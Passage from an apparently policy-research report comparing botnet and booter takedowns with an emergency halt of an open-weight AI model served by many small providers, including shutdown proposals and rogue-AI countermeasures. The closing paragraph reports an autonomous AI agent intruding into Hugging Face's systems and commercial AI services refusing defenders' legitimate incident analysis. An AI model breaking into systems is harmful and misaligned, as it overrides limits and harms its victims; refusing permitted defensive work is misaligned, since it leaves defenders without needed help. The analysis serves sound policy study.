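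The same accounts contain a serious objection to this argument. MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that became a major distributor of child sexual abuse images, on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile made almost $4.4 million in profit and left about $399,000 in server bills unpaid. The owners could therefore have afforded to keep MaxiDed running at a loss. Noroozian and colleagues themselves speculate that it was worth more to them as a source of cheap servers than as a business. Raising a bulletproof host's costs may close it only if the owners have no other reason to keep it.

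### What happened when police seized attack-selling websites

Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, known as booters, typically charge $10 to $20 a month. They are not bulletproof hosts, but they are useful for comparison because police have repeatedly acted against them and researchers can count the attacks. One way to count them is to run honeypots that imitate the misconfigured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. When a booter tries to use a honeypot in an attack, the honeypot records the intended victim's address.

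In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used such records to model the expected number of attacks each week between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for long-term growth, the time of year and the changing date of Easter. Where the counts fell well below the model, they added a term for the size of the drop and looked for an event that might explain it. For the FBI's action in December 2018, the term was −0.393, which means attacks fell to about 32% below the expected level (*e*^−0.393 ≈ 0.675).

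Vu and colleagues applied a similar model to a larger operation that began in December 2022. The last column below is the fall multiplied by its duration. The result is not halved, because each fall is an average over the whole period rather than the depth on the first day.

| Event | Fall below expected attacks | Duration | Days' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 27 |
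| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 4 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 22 |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | 8–17 |
| FBI seizes 13 more domains, May 2023 | No significant fall | – | – |

Closing a section of a hacking forum prevented more days' worth of attacks than any of the seizures. The forum's owner removed the section after a call from an FBI agent. No booter lost a server, but customers could no longer find and compare booters there, so being easy to find seems to have mattered a great deal in this market. The December 2018 action prevented more attacks in total, because weekly attacks had roughly tripled since the forum closure, according to the trend in Collier and colleagues' model.

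Comparing the Webstresser takedown with the December 2018 action suggests that removing several services at once works better than removing one, even if that one is the largest. The December action immediately took seven booters offline, including two of the three market leaders. It also involved arrests, so the number of sites was not the only difference.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Collier and colleagues identified the drops before matching them with events, which makes a coincidental match more likely. They also found a 40% fall that began in late October 2018, when a court sentenced one of the Mirai botnet's creators, and lasted eight weeks. This fall was deeper than any that followed the seizures they studied, although no booter had closed. It ended at about the time of the FBI action, so some of the fall in the new year may have continued an earlier slump. The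 researchers do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

Kopp and colleagues' *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the 2018 action, found a smaller reduction. Collier and colleagues suggest that this was because the study covered only October to January and could not adjust for seasonal changes. The study also found that one of the seized booters had registered a spare domain in June 2018 and left it unused. Three days after the seizure, that domain was among the million most visited websites, and customers' old passwords still worked.

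The 2022 result is also hard to interpret because attacks often fall over Christmas, although the police expect them to rise. In two of Vu and colleagues' four datasets, attacks fell about as much over Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as they did in 2022. In one of these, the model's estimates convert to falls of 37% in 2021 and 39% in 2022. The other two datasets show a significant fall only in 2022, so the seizures probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate of that effect as an upper limit.

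### What repeated seizures achieved

The first wave of takedowns in December 2022 took about half of working booters offline. Of the 48 that lost their domains, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours, mostly under nearly the same domain name with a different ending. Their operators announced the new addresses on Telegram, but visits to the returned sites were 80–90% lower than before.

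The second wave, in May 2023, hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. The median time from registering a new domain to launching a working site fell from eight hours to two, and the share of seized domains registered with American companies fell from 88% to 69%. Attack numbers did not change significantly, although in one of the four datasets the true change could be anywhere from a 58% fall to a 9% rise.

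Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave drove out the less committed operators and left those determined to continue. That would explain why the second wave achieved so little, but the second wave was also much smaller. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported on their own websites, survived both waves. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that repeated takedowns fail, and better evidence that authorities should measure the share of the market they remove rather than the number of domains.

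The campaign continued in September 2026, when the FBI seized the domains of NightmareStresser, one of the longest-running booters. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports that over eight years, prosecutors and investigators in Anchorage and Los Angeles had charged 12 people and seized more than 100 domains. This effort had not eliminated the market, since NightmareStresser was still operating, but that doesn't show how large the market would have been without it.

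One cheaper measure worked while it lasted. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds. The adverts appeared only in Britain, so Collier and colleagues compared Britain with the United States. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew slightly faster than before. Attacks on British targets began rising again within months of the campaign's end.

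### Does a takedown only move the crime?

Two days after McColo went offline, Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* quoted a security researcher, Ferguson, who considered it "almost a given" that the operators would set up elsewhere and already saw signs of it. Many of Atrivo's customers had likewise moved to McColo two months earlier.

Total illicit activity hardly changed after the Atrivo takedown, as would be expected if the takedown only moved crime elsewhere. After the McColo takedown and the booter seizures of 2018, and probably those of 2022, activity stayed well below its expected level for weeks or months. In every case where researchers measured total activity for long enough, it eventually returned.

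Defenders of takedowns reply that they buy time, remove some operators permanently and raise everyone's costs. The evidence for the first two claims is good. The calculations above give an idea of how much time takedowns buy. As for removing operators, Srizbi never regained its former size, and nearly half of the booters seized in December 2022 did not return. Some of their operators advertised their source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work.

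But attack numbers recovered in about six weeks without those booters. Customers who lose one seller can move to another, and new sellers can enter the market. CircleID quotes a Google report from July 2009 that called the dip after 3FN "an open invitation for opportunistic spammers". Removing an operator is still worthwhile if that person would have committed other crimes, but it should not be counted as a lasting reduction in activity.

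The claim that takedowns raise costs has the least support. No one seems to have measured whether prices for bulletproof hosting or attacks rise after a takedown. MaxiDed's customers paid a median of 40–54% more for servers that allowed abuse, a modest premium for a service that police and carriers had been attacking for years. When Media Land's fast-flux service failed in 2026, a former reseller offered a replacement at the usual market price.

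Spare capacity may explain why some recoveries take months and others days. After McColo closed, rival botnets had to grow before they could replace the missing spam. Collier and colleagues observed that small booters sometimes stopped working properly when too many customers arrived from a closed competitor. After the 2018 seizures, growth did not resume until March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. The 2022 operation fits this explanation less well. The two largest booters survived but grew no faster than before, and the recovery came from small new sites, none of which gained a large share of the market.

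## What the record implies for halting AI served by small providers

No government appears to have tried to halt an AI model that many small companies were running, so the takedowns since 2008 are only an analogy for how such a halt would go. A few recent cases come closer because they involved stolen access to AI services, or websites for making and sharing sexual deepfakes. The authorities in those cases never tried to stop everyone from running a particular model.

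Halting AI served by small providers would involve a model whose weights, the numbers produced by training, many people already have. The developer may have released it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, or someone may have leaked the weights. Dozens or hundreds of small cloud companies would then be selling inference, which means running the model to answer customers' requests. If the authorities learned that the model was dangerous, they would want all these companies to stop within hours or days. The developer could do little, because it does not operate the servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that nobody can revoke the release of open weights, and identifies the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them as the main remaining places to intervene.

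### Control servers and model servers

Closing a host does different things to a botnet and to an AI model, because the servers do different jobs.

| | Botnet control server | Server running a large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ordinary rented server | Several specialised processors with enough memory to hold the model |
| What the operator must copy to move | Small programs, message templates and address lists | The weights, about a terabyte for a very large model |
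| Visibility | Sends little traffic; researchers often find it by studying the malware | Easy to find if it sells to the public; hard to find if its owner uses it privately |
| Dependence on paying users | Low running costs, and the victims supply the computing power | High running costs, which a commercial provider has to recover from customers |
| What survives a seizure | Infected computers, idle until someone reconnects them | Copies of the weights, idle until someone loads them onto suitable processors |

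Losing a few control servers could disable a whole botnet because those servers directed the work of the other computers. A model server does the work itself, so seizing it stops only the requests it was handling and does not affect other companies running the same model. No single disconnection could have the effect that McColo's had, unless many providers happen to rent their processors from the same company.

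Botnets and AI models also differ in what survives a takedown. Infected computers keep trying to contact their control server, so defenders can count them with sinkholes or cut them off by blocking domain names. A copy of a model's weights doesn't need to contact a server, so authorities can't count the copies or cut them off in these ways. Copies also don't disappear over time, as infected computers do when their owners clean or replace them. On the other hand, a botnet operator who reconnects regains thousands of working machines at once, while someone who holds only the weights still has to find hardware to run them.

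### Copying takes minutes, but running the model takes processors

A 10 Gbit/s connection transfers a terabyte in about 13 minutes, and a 1 Gbit/s connection takes just over two hours. The size of the weights would therefore not delay a move much, and a company that wants to start offering the model may already have a copy.

Finding suitable processors may take much longer. To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit into the memory of the processors that run it. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory that customers' requests use. *Silent Brothers*, a survey of openly reachable model servers by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found that 72% of the model formats it observed were compressed to 4 bits per parameter and only 19% used 16. Compressing a one-terabyte model from 16 bits to 4 would shrink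 it to about 250 gigabytes, which fits on four such processors, usually with some loss of quality. Thirteen processors are beyond most home users, and four may be too, but neither number is large for a company.

The shortage of processors would limit displacement, a constraint with no close parallel in the spam cases. Suppose 100 equally large providers run the model, each at 70% of its capacity, and the authorities close 80 of them. Use immediately falls by 80%. Without more processors, the remaining 20 can take on some of the displaced customers, but even at full capacity they bring total use back to only 29% of its earlier level (20 ÷ 70).

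That ceiling is too low if other companies switch processors from their present work to the halted model. The same hardware can run any model that fits on it, so the supply includes machines that now serve other models or do scientific computing. How fast use recovers would then depend mostly on whether the owners of those machines were willing to rent them out to run the halted model. Reassigning a rented processor takes far less time than the months rival botnets needed to replace McColo's spam.

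### Whether lawful companies would comply

Most small AI providers are presumably lawful businesses with registered addresses, bank accounts and contracts. Unlike CyberBunker or Virtualine, they have not promised their customers to resist the police. In the Avalanche operation, ordinary hosting firms switched off most of the servers in response to abuse notices, which gives some reason to expect similar cooperation from these companies. If a provider refused, authorities could approach any larger company it depended on for its building, network or processors.

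Dependence on large companies does little to stop "nudify" websites if those companies don't cut them off. These sites use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 of them and found signs that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, while Google's sign-in service worked on 53. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also describes highly concentrated infrastructure, often run by a smaller number of connected groups. A few large companies could apparently have disrupted much of this business. Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

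The nudify sites suggest that a halt could not rely on suppliers to act unprompted. They do not show that lawful suppliers would ignore a government order, because these companies were not refusing one. Financial pressure did change policy at Civitai, a lawful website for sharing AI image models. In May 2025 it banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation.

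### What a few remaining providers could do

The fall in spam after McColo closed was worthwhile because the harm from spam depends largely on its volume. Similarly, if criminals used a model to write large numbers of phishing messages, closing most of its providers would prevent much of the harm, even if some kept operating. But if the fear is that a single user could get help with a biological weapon, a 60% reduction is of limited value, because that user needs only one working provider.

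Stopping every provider is much harder than stopping most of them. Suppose 200 companies run a model and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying an order within a day. On average, two will not obey in time, and the probability that all 200 obey is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each company's chance is 99.9%, the probability rises to 82%.

In practice the decisions would not be independent, because orders are national. Companies in one country would tend to stop together, while those in a country that issued no order could lawfully continue. American and British sanctions on Aeza, for example, did not bind its German carrier. If a single government disagreed about the danger of AI, dozens of providers could keep running. They would have few processors between them and might serve only a small share of the former customers, but their limited capacity would not help if one of the customers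 they still served were planning a catastrophic attack.

### Counting openly reachable models

The best measurements of how widely AI models have spread cover Ollama, a free program for running them on one's own machine. It has no built-in password protection, so anyone can use a server that is carelessly connected to the internet. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned all public IPv4 addresses (the older, still common type) every day from February 2025 to February 2026 for *Ollama in the Wild*. They found 10,473 open servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last, and counted 152,137 different addresses in 4,465 networks over the year.

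Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 46.69% of the observations of open Ollama servers, with each address weighted by the number of days it appeared. Assuming their share on the last day matched their share for the year, about 8,600 of that day's 16,059 open servers would have remained if those ten companies had removed all of theirs. MaxiDed's servers also came from a few large companies and hundreds of smaller sources.

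A list of addresses would quickly go out of date. On an average day about 775 new addresses appeared and 761 disappeared, nearly 6% of the total, and half of all addresses were visible on five days or fewer. Some may have been the same machines under new addresses, as with Torpig's bots. Few owners updated their servers, and at most 2.9% of the addresses running software with a known security flaw had upgraded by the end of the study. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend working through hosting companies and safer default settings rather than contacting owners one at a time. The findings also suggest that a public appeal to stop running a dangerous model would reach few of these owners.

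SentinelLABS drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar survey of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. It considers the servers impossible to "turn off" through centralised action because they are spread over thousands of networks and jurisdictions. It could not classify the network type for 19% of hosts, and it points out that a cloud company can disable a customer's server, whereas nobody has comparable control over a computer in a private home. Even so, a core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. The two surveys' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Action by a small number of companies could probably remove a large share of these servers, but it would not remove all of them.

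It is uncertain how many of the hosts are in homes. In the SentinelLABS survey, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, but a broader classification put only 32% in the telecom and residential group. Xu and colleagues used registered names to identify about 10% of addresses as home or telecom connections, but 57% of addresses had no registered name.

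Neither survey counted the small commercial providers that a halt would target. Companies that sell access to a model normally require customers to log in, and many use software other than Ollama. The open servers mostly run small models. The one observed most often, smollm2:135m, is a 271-megabyte file, about 1/3,700 the size of a terabyte model. The surveys are good evidence that small open models can no longer be recalled, but weak evidence about very large models, which most of these machines probably could not run.

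### What returned after takedowns involving AI

The clearest example of model files moving to another host followed Civitai's ban. Shortly before the ban, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified more than 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to produce images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai. The site then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to data that researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic gave to a journalist. By July 2025, users had uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

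About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one other site within roughly two months, though both figures are minimums and more copies may exist elsewhere. Civitai had announced the ban before deleting the files, which gave hundreds of volunteers time to save them. The reposted models may be used less than before, since seized booters lost most of their visitors even when they came back. Nobody appears to have compared downloads of the banned models before and after the move.

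The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that sites such as Hugging Face could adopt terms of service that let them remove models modified for harmful purposes. This would make it harder for new providers to obtain a dangerous model, but would not affect those that already had a copy. Fast removal would matter most for a leaked model, which might at first exist in only a few places.

MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known websites for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed in the same month as Civitai's ban. According to its closing notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a critical service provider had permanently ended its service, and the loss of data made it impossible to continue. The operators promised not to bring the site back. The data loss apparently made the closure final, but it would not stop a provider of an open model from returning, since the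 provider could download the weights again.

The closure did not stop deepfakes on other sites. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 48 weeks of activity on 4chan and two unnamed sites. They had to treat the closure and the US House of Representatives' vote a week earlier for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime, as a single event. For each site, they used posts in other categories of pornography to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without the closure and the vote. Deepfake posts and requests rose above the estimates, and the increase lasted.

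The two unnamed sites were already larger than MrDeepfakes, so displaced users had somewhere to go. One had more than 12,000 contributors of deepfakes and the other more than 10,000, while an earlier study counted 1,880 at MrDeepfakes. The timing fits displacement less well, because activity on one of the sites began to rise before either event. Better AI tools could also have increased deepfakes faster than other pornography that year. The increase on three sites may not have made up for the posts lost with MrDeepfakes. The study is good evidence that the two events together failed to suppress deepfakes on other sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase there.

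Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 involved models on a company's own servers. Members of the group used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's. They altered what the services would produce and resold the access, which buyers used to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports that Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024. Microsoft sued in December, obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 named four of the people it held responsible.

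Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the seizure of the network's website an effective disruption and a powerful deterrent. As evidence, it reports that members speculated about the lawsuit, blamed one another and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. This shows that the case alarmed them, but Microsoft does not say how many customers the network lost or whether other resellers replaced it. The network had also apparently targeted services run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so losing one website and its access to Microsoft's models need not have ended the business. Microsoft could revoke the stolen credentials, but the developer of an open-weight model has no comparable access to withdraw.

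### Powers that could work within days

The Avalanche takedown took four years to prepare, and the CyberBunker raid took five. Microsoft took about five months to go from discovery to a lawsuit, even though it was acting against abuse of its own service. An emergency that unfolds in hours or days would leave no time for investigations like these.

Much of that time went into tasks that might not be necessary for halting an AI. The police had to identify suspects, trace hidden servers and collect evidence for criminal trials, whereas a company that openly sells access to a model has already published its name and prices. A court also doesn't always have to know who the defendants are, since Microsoft brought its case against ten unidentified people. Authorities would need a current list of the companies running the model, contacts who answer at night and a legal basis for the order. They could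 prepare the list and contacts in advance.

The legal basis for halting an AI provider is harder to establish. McColo's carriers disconnected it without needing a government order, and carriers and processor owners could likewise drop an AI provider if their contracts allowed it. Courts can also act quickly, as they did against 3FN. But the order against 3FN required evidence that it was probably breaking the law, and a small company running a published model may not be breaking any law.

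Sanctions avoid that problem, since a government can list a company without a trial. But they are poorly suited to hundreds of small providers, because each would need its own listing, and Stark's operators moved their network to unlisted companies. Sanctions also work mainly by forbidding others to deal with a listed company, so they depend on those others noticing the listing and acting on it.

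The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request, shows that a law can set a deadline of the right length. OffSeq's *DOJ seizes CFAKE, SOCFAKE deepfake nude sites under TAKE IT DOWN Act* reports that American authorities used the act to seize two deepfake websites after a warning from Italy, and that a suspect was arrested in France. However, the act covers publishing images and does not let anyone order a company to stop running a model. It is unclear whether any government in late 2026 has the power to stop all providers of a particular model within hours, even inside its own borders.

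### Proposals for an emergency halt

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list measures that governments could prepare for a halt and rate how developed the technology for each one is. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think governments may need to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments of AI processors or to inspecting and limiting data centres. Processors that report their own location and ways to monitor home computers are much less developed.

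These grades suggest that a halt could reach small providers whose processors are in known data centres. Barnett and colleagues also propose concentrating AI processors in a few registered data centres. This would make an emergency order far easier to carry out, but could also force many small providers to close or become tenants of larger ones. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system in an emergency if it is confined to data centres, but are unsure whether any shutdown is feasible if it has spread widely to personal computers. They warn that once powerful weights are public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. Most of the plans they examine therefore depend on limiting open releases beforehand.

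The simplest way to shut down a data centre is to disconnect its power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this would harm other customers if the building also hosts important ordinary computing. The 3FN order harmed lawful websites in the same way. An operator could instead unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors could check this with cameras or visits. That requires more cooperation from the operator and more inspectors, and both would be hard to secure at hundreds of small sites in one day.

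*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes responses to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, scaled to the severity of the incident. The mildest affect at most one data centre. More severe ones include shutting down groups of processors or whole cloud regions, and the most extreme would shut down power and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to need action at only two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many. A model served by many small providers is spread across many data centres from the start, even if no AI system is acting on its own.

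Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting restrictions before removing the threat, since the danger could return almost unchanged, as Srizbi briefly did when FireEye stopped buying its domains. If a model has been published, the threat may be impossible to remove because copies remain. A halt would then have to continue, as the blocks on Avalanche's domains did, until the model was no longer dangerous. That could happen fairly soon if the danger came from specific software flaws the model could exploit, since a few weeks might be enough to repair the most important ones. It would take much longer if the model gave useful help with biological weapons.

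In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines a more extreme situation, asking whether the United States could, alone and at short notice, stop an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. The options are electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI systems built to fight the first. Vermeer finds none of them reliable, and the first two would cause enormous damage. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so these findings do not apply to the orders and disconnections that would stop small commercial providers. The paper also concludes that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, which is relevant to small providers too, given how long the international hosting operations took to arrange.

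Authorities would also need to know which model to stop. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, a key need was to establish who was responsible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes methods that could help with part of this, such as inferring which original model a modified version comes from and marking weights in a way that survives modification. These methods would help an inspector who can examine a provider's copy, but an investigator who sees only an attack may have much less evidence.

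A mistaken or overly broad halt could also hurt people defending against an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how the company's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial AI services refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the team completed the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on the company's own hardware. OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased research models as the main cause of the intrusion. An order to stop running GLM 5.2 that week would have deprived the defenders of the model they were using without affecting the attacker's.
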